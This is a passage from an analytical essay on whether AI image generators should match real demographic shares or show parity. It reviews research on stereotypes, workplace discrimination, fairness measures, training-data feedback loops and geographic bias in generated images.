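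These effects are much larger than the 7 points that Kay and colleagues found, probably because participants knew nothing about perukers, whereas someone who has heard of surgeons all their life has other evidence. The hiring choice was also hypothetical, and participants had little to go on besides the applicants' pictures. A real employer would have qualifications and references, which usually outweigh a stereotype. The experiment shows that the mix of pictures people see can affect a choice they make straight afterwards, when they know almost nothing else.

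The pictures people are offered can also influence which ones they use. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults. Participants made fewer stereotyped choices when they were offered fewer stereotypical AI pictures, but making them aware of the stereotypes didn't always stop them from choosing such pictures. Kay and colleagues found that people picking one search result for a business presentation were also more likely to choose pictures that matched the majority gender in an occupation, even after allowing for how professional the pictures looked. A generator that offers balanced sets may therefore affect which pictures end up in brochures more than it affects the beliefs of the person who asked for them.

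None of these experiments measured real hiring decisions or choices of training. The evidence that examples can change careers comes from exposure to real people rather than pictures.

### Women leaders in Indian villages

Many schemes to attract girls into science or engineering are based on the idea that seeing a woman in an unusual role weakens stereotypes and widens ambitions. In 2018, Maria Olsson and Sarah Martiny reviewed the research on girls and women and found mixed evidence for this idea.

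Some of the best field evidence comes from India, where a 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council leadership posts for women. West Bengal selected the villages at random, so Lori Beaman and colleagues could compare villages that had to have a woman leader with villages that didn't. For a 2009 paper, they asked villagers to judge leaders in recorded speeches and written stories that were identical except for the leader's gender. Men in villages that had never had a reserved post rated the women as less effective, but this bias disappeared in villages that had had one.

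Villagers who had lived under a woman leader came to think women more capable of leading, but they still preferred male leaders as much as before. Their opinion of women's ability changed only with time. They rated their own woman leader as less effective than a man the first time they had one, but not the second time. After ten years of quotas, women were more likely to stand for and win unreserved seats in villages with continuous exposure to women leaders.

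Beaman and colleagues reported in 2012 that parents usually had higher ambitions for sons than for daughters, but that having a woman as village leader for two terms reduced this gap by 25%. It also reduced the same gap in teenagers' own ambitions by 32% and closed the gap in schooling between girls and boys.

There is little reason to expect similar results from generated pictures. A village leader decides where wells and roads go, and people can judge her work over several years. Viewers see a picture of a woman surgeon for a few seconds, and it gives no evidence that she exists or operates well. It may even make her look bad at her job. Kay and colleagues found that search results showing someone of the less common gender in a job tended to look less professional and less competent. They call this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the caricatures that appeared in searches for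 that occupation. A generator could show equal numbers of men and women and still lead viewers to take the women less seriously.

In a large experiment in French high schools, Thomas Breda and colleagues sent women scientists into classrooms for about an hour. The visits reduced stereotyped views of science jobs and made high-achieving girls in their final year more likely to enter selective, male-dominated science programmes. The most effective visitors made the careers attractive without dwelling on how few women worked in them. Supporters of parity can use this finding to answer the argument that people need to see a gap in order to close it. An accurate picture of 93 men and seven women shows a girl the obstacle, but that may be the wrong thing to emphasise if the aim is for her to apply.

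### Pictures that show more equality than there is

Conversely, balanced pictures could wrongly persuade people that a problem has gone away. Americans already tend to make this error about race. In 2017, Michael Kraus, Julian Rucker and Jennifer Richeson asked Black and White Americans to estimate how Black people's income, wealth and other economic resources compared with White people's, and checked the answers against official figures. On average, participants overestimated present equality by about 25%. Those who believed more strongly that the world is fair made larger errors.

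Kraus and colleagues didn't vary what participants had seen, so their results can't show that pictures cause the error. The results do suggest that many viewers won't correct a flattering picture from their own knowledge. This matters more for race and wealth than for occupations and gender, where average estimates follow the real pattern closely.

Organisations offer a closer comparison, since many publish pictures that look more diverse than their staff or students. Timothy Pippert and colleagues examined more than 10,000 photographs in US college recruitment brochures in 2013 and found that Black students made up a much larger share of the students pictured than of the actual student body. In 2000, the University of Wisconsin even pasted a Black student into a photograph of a football crowd.

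Such signals can make people slower to recognise discrimination. In experiments that Cheryl Kaiser and colleagues published in 2013, participants read about companies with or without diversity programmes or awards. White participants took a discrimination complaint less seriously when the company had such a programme or award, even when they also saw evidence that it treated minorities unfairly. Men responded the same way to complaints by women. Exaggerating diversity can also hurt the people it is meant to attract. Kathryn Kroeper and colleagues found in 2022 that companies that exaggerated their gender diversity seemed insincere and left women more worried about how they would be treated.

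A company brochure describes a particular company, so these findings apply most directly when an organisation uses generated pictures of "our team". They apply less well when a generator draws an unnamed doctor, because the picture doesn't make any particular employer look fairer than it is. The possible harm is more diffuse, in that people who see many balanced pictures of surgeons might conclude that surgery has no barriers left and oppose efforts to remove those that remain. Puddifoot has a similar worry about media that show equal numbers of women and men in science.

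Nobody seems to have tested generated pictures for this effect. AlDahoul and colleagues came closest. Their image sets with equal shares lowered participants' estimates of how many workers were White or male, but they didn't ask whether participants thought discrimination had declined or would support action against it. Believing that 40% of surgeons are women is a factual mistake, but it becomes a political problem only if it changes what people are willing to do, and whether it does is still a guess.

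### An experiment that would decide the matter

In 2015, Kay and colleagues listed three designs for image search: results that exaggerate stereotypes, results that match reality, and balanced results. They declined to choose one. No published experiment appears to have compared the effects of all three on both beliefs and attitudes over months.

Sim and colleagues come closest, but none of their groups saw pictures that matched real demographic shares, and they didn't ask participants to estimate those shares. Some participants from the first study repeated the association test about ten weeks later, but none of the paper's main conclusions depend on that retest. AlDahoul and colleagues did ask for estimates, but compared extreme skews with equal shares and tested people immediately.

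A better experiment would randomly assign people to five groups. The first would see a generator's usual skewed pictures, the second pictures that match real shares, the third pictures with equal shares, and the fourth only pictures of objects. The fifth would see equal shares with the real figure printed beside the pictures, to test whether a note can prevent false beliefs without undoing any benefit. Each participant would see 40 pictures a week for three months, or 480 in total, far more than in any of the studies above. Ideally, the pictures would appear in ordinary use, such as in a news feed, so that the experiment's purpose was less obvious.

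Researchers would then measure all the outcomes in the same people before they saw any pictures, right after they saw the last ones, and again one and six months later. Participants would estimate the real shares of women and men in each job, and the researchers would score these estimates against workforce statistics. Participants would also take an association test, say whether they thought women faced barriers in each job and whether men were better suited to it, and choose between applicants with full CVs. A parallel study in schools could record which subjects pupils went on to take.

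The choice of jobs matters a great deal. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups whose answers have a standard deviation σ, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / δ²

people. If estimates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting the 3-point difference that Kay's equation predicts for orthopaedic surgeons takes about 390 people per group. For doctors in general, where the predicted difference is about 0.8 points, it takes nearly 6,000. An experiment on doctors could easily find nothing and prove nothing, so researchers should use very unequal jobs, including some done mostly by women.

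Detecting a change in associations requires even larger groups, about 1,570 people each for a change of a tenth of a standard deviation. With five groups and a quarter of participants dropping out, the researchers would have to recruit about 10,500 people. That is several times the size of any picture experiment described here, but feasible for online research. Sim and colleagues paid about $5 for a 15-minute session. At that rate, four testing sessions per person would cost at most $210,000, not counting payment for viewing the pictures.

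If the equal set made people overestimate the number of women surgeons for months and changed nothing else, the case for a proportional target would be stronger. If the set barely changed estimates but led more people to hire women or more girls to choose the subject, the case for parity would be stronger. If it did both, developers would have to decide how much misinformation to accept for a gain in opportunity. If all the groups looked the same six months later, the effects of pictures on viewers would give little support to either target.

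## How far occupational shares reflect discrimination, and what follows for using them

Using real shares can also reproduce the results of discrimination, which is an objection regardless of how the pictures affect viewers. If discrimination has kept women out of surgery, a generator that accurately shows 7% women among orthopaedic surgeons copies the result of that discrimination. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the present share comes from discrimination, which researchers can estimate only roughly.

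### How an accurate share can record an injustice

A workforce survey leaves out people who would have done a job under fairer conditions. Sometimes the law kept them out, as in 1873, when the US Supreme Court let Illinois refuse Myra Bradwell a licence to practise law because she was a woman.

Employers can have much the same effect without a law. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the Supreme Court. She graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but law firms offered her nothing better than a job as a legal secretary.

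Unequal schooling reduces the number of qualified people before employers make any hiring decisions. Hsieh and colleagues cite research showing that Harvard, Princeton and Yale discriminated against Black people, women and Jews in admissions until the late 1960s, and that Black children in the South attended underfunded public schools in the 1950s.

People also anticipate these barriers. A girl who expected to be treated like O'Connor had less reason to pay for law school. If she never applied, no employer had to reject her, and the survey would record only that few women were lawyers.

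### US occupations since 1960

In 1960, 94% of US doctors and lawyers were white men, and by 2010, 62% were. An image generator with a proportional target for 1960 would have had to make 94 of every 100 doctors and lawyers white men, and its pictures would have been accurate. Hsieh and colleagues argue that groups' innate talent for these jobs can't have changed much in 50 years, which means many talented women and Black men must have been doing other work in 1960.

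They estimated the barriers from US census and survey data on people aged 25 to 54, comparing white women, Black women and Black men with white men in 66 occupations and in work at home. In their model, people have different talents for different jobs, and each person chooses the job that is best for them, given its pay, the cost of training and how much their group likes the work. The model treats discrimination by employers as a tax on pay, and bad schools and exclusion from colleges as an extra cost of training.

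The model combines both barriers into one number, τ, which is 1 for white men by assumption. In the main version,

τ = (p_g / p_m)^(−1/θ) × (w_g / w_m)^(−(1−η))

Here p_g/p_m is how likely members of a group are to do the job compared with white men, and w_g/w_m is their relative pay when young. The researchers set θ, which is higher when people's talents vary less between jobs, to 2, and η, the effect of spending on training, to 0.103. Suppose women are a quarter as likely as white men to do a job and earn 70% as much in it. Then τ is 2 × 1.38, or about 2.8.

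For white women who were doctors or lawyers, τ fell from about 10 in 1960 to below 2 in 2010. τ covers both pay discrimination and the obstacles that kept women from training. If pay discrimination had been the only barrier, a τ of 10 would mean that these women received a tenth of what their work was worth, compared with men, which is implausible.

Hsieh and colleagues follow generations of workers to separate the effects of barriers to training from those of employer discrimination. Poor schooling affects people for their whole careers, while a decline in employer discrimination should help workers of all ages at once. White women's pay gap shrank mostly from one generation to the next rather than during their careers, so barriers to training probably mattered more. Overall, falling barriers account for about 41% of the growth in US market output per person between 1960 and 2010. Falling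 barriers to training alone would have produced 36% of the growth, and falling employer discrimination alone 8%.

If few women wanted to be lawyers in 1960, the model implies that employers would have had to pay women relatively well to attract them, but the pay gap was no smaller in skilled jobs. This argument assumes that people choose jobs mainly by talent. If they choose only by taste, falling barriers alone explain 6% of growth, though barriers and changing preferences together still explain 20%. "Preferences" in the model also include social norms against women or Black men doing skilled work, so they aren't the same as free choice.

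The most useful result for image generators comes from a check on the main finding, in which Hsieh and colleagues assumed that no barriers were left in 2010 and that all remaining differences reflected talent. Falling barriers still explained 36% of growth. The study is therefore good evidence that barriers shaped occupational shares in 1960, but it can't show how far they shape present shares. In the main version, removing the barriers that remained in 2010 would raise output by 9.9%, whereas under the check's assumption there were none to remove.

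### Experiments on hiring

Field experiments give more direct evidence about employers. Researchers send fictitious applications that differ only in the gender or race the name suggests, and count how many employers reply.

The results for race are fairly consistent. In 2017, Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 28 US experiments and found that since 1989, white applicants had received 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The gap for Black applicants had not narrowed in 25 years. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, and a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies.

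*Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 US experiments from 1990 to 2022, with 243,202 job applications, and found no significant gender discrimination overall. But the gender mix of an occupation predicted which applicants employers favoured. In jobs done mostly by women, white women received more callbacks than white men, though it found no such advantage for Black women.

Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender Composition Predicts Gender Bias*, found a similar pattern across more than 26 countries. Being a woman hurt applicants in male-dominated occupations, which tend to pay better, and helped them in female-dominated ones. The average over 57 studies, a 1.2-point advantage for women, hides both effects.

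*On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer and colleagues, 2023) covers 85 experiments from 1976 to 2020, with 361,645 job applications. In typically male or mixed jobs, employers' preference for men disappeared over time and, from 2009, slightly reversed. Discrimination against men in typically female jobs stayed about the same. Schaerer and colleagues also asked scientists and members of the public to forecast the results, and both groups expected more bias against women to remain than the experiments showed.

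The two international reviews disagree about typically male jobs, perhaps because Galos and Coppock's averages include older experiments. Park and Oh also warn that pooling countries with different labour markets can hide what happens in any one of them.

Studies of one profession can conflict too. In a 2012 experiment, science professors rated an applicant for laboratory manager as less competent when the application had a woman's name. According to *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, a post on the blog *Unsafe Science*, a later replication and extension with more than 1,100 academics in science and engineering found a preference for women. Lee Jussim co-wrote the replication.

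Even where employers discriminate, bias at one stage explains only part of a large gap. Suppose 14% of the qualified applicants for a job are Black and white applicants get 36% more offers. Black people would then be about 11% of those hired. They are 5.4% of US physicians, so if medical employers had a similar bias, most of the gap would still have other causes, such as unequal schooling.

Small biases can also add up. If half of the people who might enter an occupation are women, and women's chances are 10% lower than men's at a single stage, women will make up 47% of those who get through. If this happens at five stages, from school subjects to promotion, the figure falls to 37%. To reach the 7% found in orthopaedic surgery, women's overall chances would have to be about a thirteenth of men's. Hiring experiments can't measure most of this cumulative effect, because they give female applicants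 the qualifications that unequal schooling might have denied them.

### What women and men want to do

Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in what people want to do. In 2009, Rong Su, James Rounds and Patrick Armstrong combined the results of interest tests taken by about half a million people. Men preferred working with things and women preferred working with people. Their averages differed by 0.93 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological difference.

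A gap of that size could produce very unequal occupations without any discrimination. If interest in things follows a bell curve for both women and men, and a job attracts only people above the male average, women would be about 26% of those people. If the job attracts only people at least one standard deviation above that average, women would be about 14%.

Researchers disagree about where the interests come from. Some point to girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a condition that exposes them to unusually high levels of androgens before birth. In a 2011 study, Adriene Beltz, Jane Swanson and Sheri Berenbaum found that girls and women with the condition were more interested in things than those without it. This suggests a biological influence, though parents may also treat these girls differently.

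Other researchers stress surroundings and expectations. In 2009, Sapna Cheryan and colleagues showed that women became more interested in computer science when the room they were in had nature posters instead of Star Trek posters and video games. Women's share of US computer science degrees fell from about 37% in the mid-1980s to under 20% by 2010, a drop much too fast for biology to explain.

These findings are compatible, because biology could create an average difference that upbringing enlarges. But nobody knows how much each contributes, and the answer may vary by occupation. The preference for people over things could explain why women make up 67% of paediatricians and a smaller share of orthopaedic surgeons, but so could discrimination in surgical training.

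Whether a choice shaped by stereotypes is free is also a moral question, which better data couldn't settle. If a girl avoids engineering because everyone around her thinks it is for boys, some people would call her choice free and others would call it a result of unfair treatment. A developer who wanted to remove the effects of discrimination from a target would have to choose between these views.

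### One occupation, three targets

Suppose women are 20% of an occupation, and barriers have reduced the number of women in it to a fraction b of what it would otherwise be, without changing the number of men. If s is the present share of women, the share without barriers is

s / (s + b(1 − s))

The table applies this formula under three assumptions about the causes.

| Assumed cause of the 20% share | b | Share without barriers |
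|---|---|---|
| Free choices and equal treatment | 1 | 20% |
| Employers hire equally qualified women three quarters as often as men | 0.75 | 25% |
| The same hiring bias, and unequal schooling halves the number of women who qualify | 0.375 | 40% |

All three assumptions fit the same workforce survey, and none gives a target of 50% women. The target would be 50% only if barriers had cut the number of women to exactly a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. If barriers had cut it to a fifth, the share of women without discrimination would be 56%.

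Shares in real occupations are harder to correct. The formula multiplies the effects of hiring and schooling as if they were independent, but more women might train if they expected fair treatment from employers. Women who entered this occupation would also leave others, so a developer would have to recalculate the shares for those too.

Occupational shares also change slowly, because most workers entered years ago. If careers last 40 years and half of all new entrants are women from now on, an occupation that is 20% women today will still be only about 28% women in ten years. So a "share without discrimination" could mean the share among people entering now, or the share in the whole occupation if the barriers had never existed.

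A developer could still publish an estimate as its target, but would lose the main practical advantage of real shares, which is that anyone can check them against official figures. Two careful developers could publish 25% and 40% for the same occupation, and no survey would show which was right.

### What you see, or all equal

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design software that makes decisions about people. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, the qualities a decision ought to depend on, from the observed space, the measurements available. For instance, a university may care about an applicant's potential but can see only test scores and grades.

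Nobody can compare measurements directly with people's underlying qualities, so designers have to assume how the two are related. Under the assumption called "what you see is what you get", the measurements closely reflect the qualities. Under "we're all equal", groups have nearly the same underlying qualities, and differences in their measured results come from biased measurement.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) applies this to reoffending. If police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, arrest records overstate that group's reoffending. But the true rates typically can't be measured, so neither can the size of the overstatement.

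Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". A university may accept that groups of applicants differ when they apply but choose to treat them as equal, because the differences come from things like the quality of local schools. On this reading, the assumption is a policy, so it doesn't need to be factually true.

For the occupation with 20% women, the assumption "what you see is what you get" leads to a target of 20%. The assumption "we're all equal" leads to about 50%, because women are about half of the population. The other two targets, 25% and 40%, fall between these and are legitimate, since *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) treats each assumption as something that can be true to varying degrees.

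For race, the "we're all equal" assumption leads to population shares rather than parity. Under population shares, about 14% of US doctors would be Black, compared with 25% under parity among four groups. Anyone who defends equal shares by citing the effects of discrimination therefore needs another reason to go beyond population shares.

Acting on a wrong assumption can also be unfair. Friedler and colleagues show that if groups really differ in the relevant ability, forcing equal results discriminates against the group that is better at the task.

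### Preserving or changing past bias

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness measures by how they treat past bias. They call a measure bias preserving if software that perfectly reproduced the historical decisions would always pass it. If a company has mostly hired men, hiring software could pass such a measure by continuing to do so. Software that perfectly reproduced past decisions could fail a bias-transforming measure, such as one that requires equal success rates for each group. By their count, 13 of the 20 measures in a 2018 review are bias preserving.

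Their main example is the algorithm that set A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It adjusted students' grades to match their school's past results. Because it reproduced the past quite faithfully, strong students at schools with weak records received lower grades than they deserved, and this disproportionately affected poorer students and those from ethnic minorities.

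Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about individuals, because EU law aims to reduce inequality, not just avoid adding to it. They admit that such measures can do harm. For example, if a bank lent to every group at the same rate without considering income, some borrowers in poorer groups might go bankrupt.

On this classification, a test against workforce statistics is bias preserving, because a generator that copied the workforce exactly would always pass. A parity test is bias transforming, and so is a test against the 25% or 40% target, since both targets adjust the present share based on a judgement about its causes.

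### When nobody's job is at stake

The case against preserving bias is weaker for pictures than for decisions about real people. A student whom the A-level algorithm marked down lost a university place, but no woman loses a post when a generator draws a male surgeon. The student's grade could also be compared with the student's actual abilities. There is no fact about whether an invented surgeon deserved the job, so there is no right decision to compare the picture with.

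Wachter and colleagues say that the choice of measure matters less when people use it to investigate a system than when they use it to make decisions. Showing the workforce as it is resembles an investigation in some ways, but a generator's default pictures may reach millions of people who aren't using them to investigate the workforce.

The risks of changing the shares are lower too. Showing more women surgeons can't bankrupt anyone or put an unqualified person in an operating theatre. The main risk is that some viewers may form less accurate beliefs, which is the part of Gendler's dilemma that applies to image generators. Critics of real shares therefore need to show that reproducing an unjust pattern in images helps perpetuate it in real life.

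### Whether pictures help to keep the pattern going

Critics describe a feedback loop in which skewed pictures shape people's beliefs about who belongs in a job, those beliefs affect who enters it, and later photographs show the resulting workforce. Generated pictures also spread online, and developers may use them to train the next generator.

The evidence for the first step is that pictures shift beliefs modestly and briefly. The evidence for the second comes from real women leaders and visiting scientists, not from pictures of invented workers, so the loop through the workforce is still a plausible guess.

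Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) studied the loop through training data more directly in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They took nearly 2.8 million captioned pictures and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them with Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same captions. They trained OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, on each version and ran a similar test on captioning models. As the share of generated pictures rose, biases involving gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone increased in some tests and decreased in others.

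Chen and colleagues suggest that the original pictures may already have contained the same biases, and that the models may have learned less about how groups look from Stable Diffusion's blurry faces. Using the original captions as prompts may also have limited amplification, because Seshadri and colleagues found almost none when they prompted with captions. People who post generated pictures online often use much shorter prompts.

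Chen and colleagues trained models that analyze images, so the experiment doesn't settle what would happen to image generators. They also replaced the images only once, whereas a feedback loop would run through many rounds.

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) did run repeated rounds, but without retraining. A generator drew a picture from a prompt such as "a person doing sports", a second model described it in 50 to 60 words, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. Over successive rounds, the people in the pictures tended to become younger and, mainly for prompts about emotions, more often female. Repetition can therefore change who appears in pictures, but not always in favour of men.

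The effect of retraining should depend heavily on whether developers keep the real photographs. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) distinguishes a pure synthetic loop, in which each model learns only from the previous model's pictures, from an accumulation loop, in which developers add generated pictures to the real ones.

Suppose women make up 40% of the people in real photographs of a profession, and each generator sharpens its training data with k = 1.26. By the formula for distribution sharpening, the first generator would show 37.5% women. If each later generator trained only on the previous one's images, the tenth would show less than 2%. If developers instead kept the real photographs and added an equal number of generated images to the training data each round, the tenth would show roughly 30%. With k = 1, the share would stay at 40% in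 both cases.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured k over ten rounds of real training. But they show that this part of the feedback argument counts against exaggerating real shares, not against using them. A generator that matched the workforce would add pictures with the same mix as the photographs. It could still slow change, because old generated pictures would keep showing 40% women after the profession had reached 50%. Developers could reduce this by updating the target and leaving old generated pictures out of the training data.

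### An honest record of injustice

Supporters of real shares can also argue that concealing the results of discrimination makes it harder to fight. If pictures of lawyers in 1960 had shown equal numbers of women and men, they would have hidden the exclusion that O'Connor faced. Wachter and colleagues make the related argument that people need to understand why institutions made unfair decisions before they can correct the results.

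That point supports keeping a record of causes, but pictures are a poor one. A hundred pictures of surgeons, 93 of them men, show that women are rare in the field but not whether the reason is biased training, long hours or a lack of interest. Anyone investigating discrimination would learn more from hiring records and workforce surveys, which stay the same whatever images a generator produces.

The argument for matching real demographics is much stronger when the picture is meant as a record. A history teacher who asks for a typical US law firm in 1960 needs a room full of white men, along with a sentence explaining why the women were secretaries.

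## Which population to match when images depict countries and cultures

A prompt for a US law firm in 1960 includes a country and a year, so anyone can look up who worked in such firms. When the prompt is just "a doctor", with no country or year, there is no single real share to match. Women are about 39% of doctors in the US, under a quarter in Japan and nearly three quarters in Latvia.

### Country, language or world

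The obvious choice is to match the population of the user's own country, and OpenAI wants its defaults to become more local. That works well when someone in Riga needs a picture of a doctor for a local leaflet, but badly when the same person is designing a website for a hospital in Osaka.

The language of the prompt is another clue to which population to match. A prompt in Latvian probably concerns Latvia, but one in English could come from almost anywhere. The "English-speaking population" lives mostly in the United States if it includes only native speakers, but mostly elsewhere if it includes everyone who speaks English.

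Nizam and Davis's system offers the option of worldwide figures, which favour no country but hardly exist for race. Calculating the worldwide share of "Black or African American" doctors would require sorting doctors in Brazil and India into categories designed for the US.

Even for gender, a worldwide figure depends on how much each country counts. Suppose the world consists of two countries.

| | Large country | Small country |
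|---|---|---|
| People | 90 million | 10 million |
| Doctors | 180,000 | 45,000 |
| Women among doctors | 25% | 75% |

If w is the weight of the large country, the target share of women is

s = 25w + 75(1 − w)

The target share of women among doctors is 50% if the countries are weighted equally, 30% if they are weighted by population, and 35% if they are weighted by number of doctors. Only the 35% figure is the actual share of women among all 225,000 doctors. The 50% figure uses real statistics from both countries, but it is a parity target because it gives the countries equal weight.

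Without equal weights, small countries almost vanish. If pictures of "a person" followed world population, about 18 in 100 would show someone from India and 4 would show someone from the US, but only about one in 4,400 would show a Latvian. With equal weights for the 193 members of the United Nations, India and Latvia would each get one picture in 193, which is hard to defend to Indians. A country that split in two would also double its share, as a racial group does when a developer lists its parts separately.

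### Which countries the defaults resemble

Generators already favour some places when a prompt names none. In *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) showed 540 people in 27 countries pictures of ten common things, such as houses, roads and weddings. Each participant rated 80 pictures from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion on how well they reflected the participant's own surroundings, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (to a great extent). Half the pictures came from prompts that named the participant's country, and the rest came from prompts that named no country.

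| Participants' country | No country named | Own country named | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Average of 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

The rise in ratings is probably a better guide than the raw scores, because the same people gave both ratings, so it matters less if one country's participants rated generously. Naming the country barely changed the American participants' ratings but greatly changed those of the Japanese participants.

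When prompts didn't name a country, scores were higher in countries with more people (a correlation of .64) and had no relation to income per head. The correlation doesn't show that the generators matched world population, because the scores measure how much the images resemble a country, not its share of the images, and a plain road can resemble roads in many countries. The researchers tried to recruit in 88 countries but got enough answers in only 27, which didn't include China, Indonesia or Nigeria.

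The American default seen in DALL-E 2 and early Stable Diffusion persists in newer models. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five of them on six countries and found that prompts that named no country produced modern-looking, US-like pictures.

Part of the problem arises before a generator draws anything. Many commercial systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt, and users typically can't switch this off. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They started with 280 everyday English prompts, such as "a living room". They then added a place and translated the prompts to suit it, for 31 combinations of language and place. To measure how much the place changed the rewriting, they used

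distance = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

where e₀ and e₁ are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the rewritten prompt without and with the place.

The version that named the US was closest to the one that named no place, and versions that named non-Western and non-English-speaking places were much further from it. A living room in Nigeria should differ from one that could be anywhere, so distance alone isn't a fault. But the systems also added the same narrow set of words to prompts on unrelated subjects, and many of those words were recognisable stereotypes.

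Urman and colleagues then gave original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. The comparison showed that the rewriting itself caused some of the stereotyping in the pictures, though it covered only English prompts for the US, the UK, Australia and India. An auditor who examined only the image model would miss this cause.

### Shared beliefs about nations

Average beliefs about national character, unlike those about who does which job, hardly follow the facts at all.

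The best-known test is *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures* (Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues, 2005). Nearly 4,000 people, mostly students, described the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales, such as anxious to calm. The researchers compared the averages with personality tests in which people had described either themselves or someone they knew well. The averages were reliable, so each culture had a shared image of itself, but their median correlation with the tests was .04. The averages also differed much more between cultures than the test results did. People placed the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian for conscientiousness, while the largest gap between any two cultures in the ratings of real individuals was 8 points.

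Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, blamed the tests. People may rate themselves by comparison with their compatriots, just as women may compare themselves with other women, and this reference-group effect could give a very diligent nation an ordinary average score. As evidence, they showed that likely signs of a conscientious population, such as a fast pace of life, correlated strongly with national stereotypes but not with self-reports or peer reports. Another problem, described in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020), is that Japanese respondents give extreme answers less often than Americans, which may lower Japan's average score for conscientiousness.

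McCrae, Chan and colleagues (2013) replied with new data from 26 cultures in *The Inaccuracy of National Character Stereotypes*. Lee Jussim, who usually defends the accuracy of stereotypes, was a co-author. The overall correlation between beliefs and test results was .12 for national character, compared with .74 for age and .67 for gender on the same questionnaire. The higher correlations show that the questionnaire can detect accurate beliefs, but they don't answer the reference-group objection, because comparing old and young people within a country doesn't depend on national standards.

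McCrae and colleagues have better evidence on that point. In *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries*, people from different countries rated the same fictional characters. McCrae and colleagues say the raters' standards differed little, though the study covered only one of the five main personality traits. They also point to Canada and the US, whose measured personality profiles are similar (.66) but whose images of themselves are nearly opposite (−.53). If the two countries judge people by the same standards, at least one of those images must be wrong.

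As for the signs of conscientiousness, people may assume that rich nations are hard-working. Across US states, where everyone presumably has similar standards, richer states scored slightly lower on conscientiousness. McCrae and colleagues admit that their arguments aren't definitive, and the critics' case is strongest on conscientiousness. But nobody has shown that national character stereotypes are accurate in general.

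Someone who wants images to match real demographics can defend a picture of a male surgeon with workforce figures that most people roughly know, but no comparable figures support a picture of a reserved Englishman. Research on national stereotypes shows that a belief about a country can be widely shared, stable and wrong, so a picture that viewers immediately recognise as "Russian" isn't necessarily accurate. That research covers only personality, though, and people may know more about a country's clothes and buildings.

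### Dress, houses and streets

*OASIS Uncovers* tries to measure national stereotypes in pictures against real shares. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) score an attribute as

Ψ = max(0, P − P*)

where P is its share in the pictures and P* its share in the real population. In their example, "a photo of an Iranian person" mostly produces bearded men in turbans and religious dress. They report that stereotypes are worse for nationalities with a smaller presence on the internet.

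P* comes from censuses and online sources, but no census records how many people wear turbans. A developer who wants a proportional target needs that figure. An auditor can see that this picture of Iran is wrong without it, because few Iranians other than clerics and members of some ethnic minorities wear turbans. Housing is somewhat easier to measure, since household surveys in many poorer countries record what floors, walls and roofs are made of, but these surveys count households rather than what someone would see from the street.

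The real share of paved roads in a country depends on whether it is measured by road length or by where people drive. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used four open generators to make 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things in 16 countries. Dirt or gravel roads appeared in the backgrounds of 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, while 85% of those for the US showed paved roads. By the CIA World Factbook's estimates, about 69% of Nigeria's road length is unpaved, compared with about 35% in the US. Although the contrast in the pictures looks like a crude stereotype, those of Nigeria are fairly close to the real share by length, and those of the US show too many paved roads. Measured by where people drive, the paved share is probably much higher in both countries, because traffic concentrates on main roads and in cities.

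A language model that can analyse images also rated how wealthy each scene looked, from 1 to 5. India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, and Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the UK averaged 3.53. The second group is in fact richer, so a gap isn't necessarily an error, and the ratings can't show whether this one is too large. The evidence that the pictures are too alike is better. The researchers applied the same measures to GeoDE, a collection of real photographs from around the world. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety in how objects looked was 0.60 in the photographs and 0.44 in the generated pictures. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) likewise concludes that an early Stable Diffusion model showed too little variety within countries.

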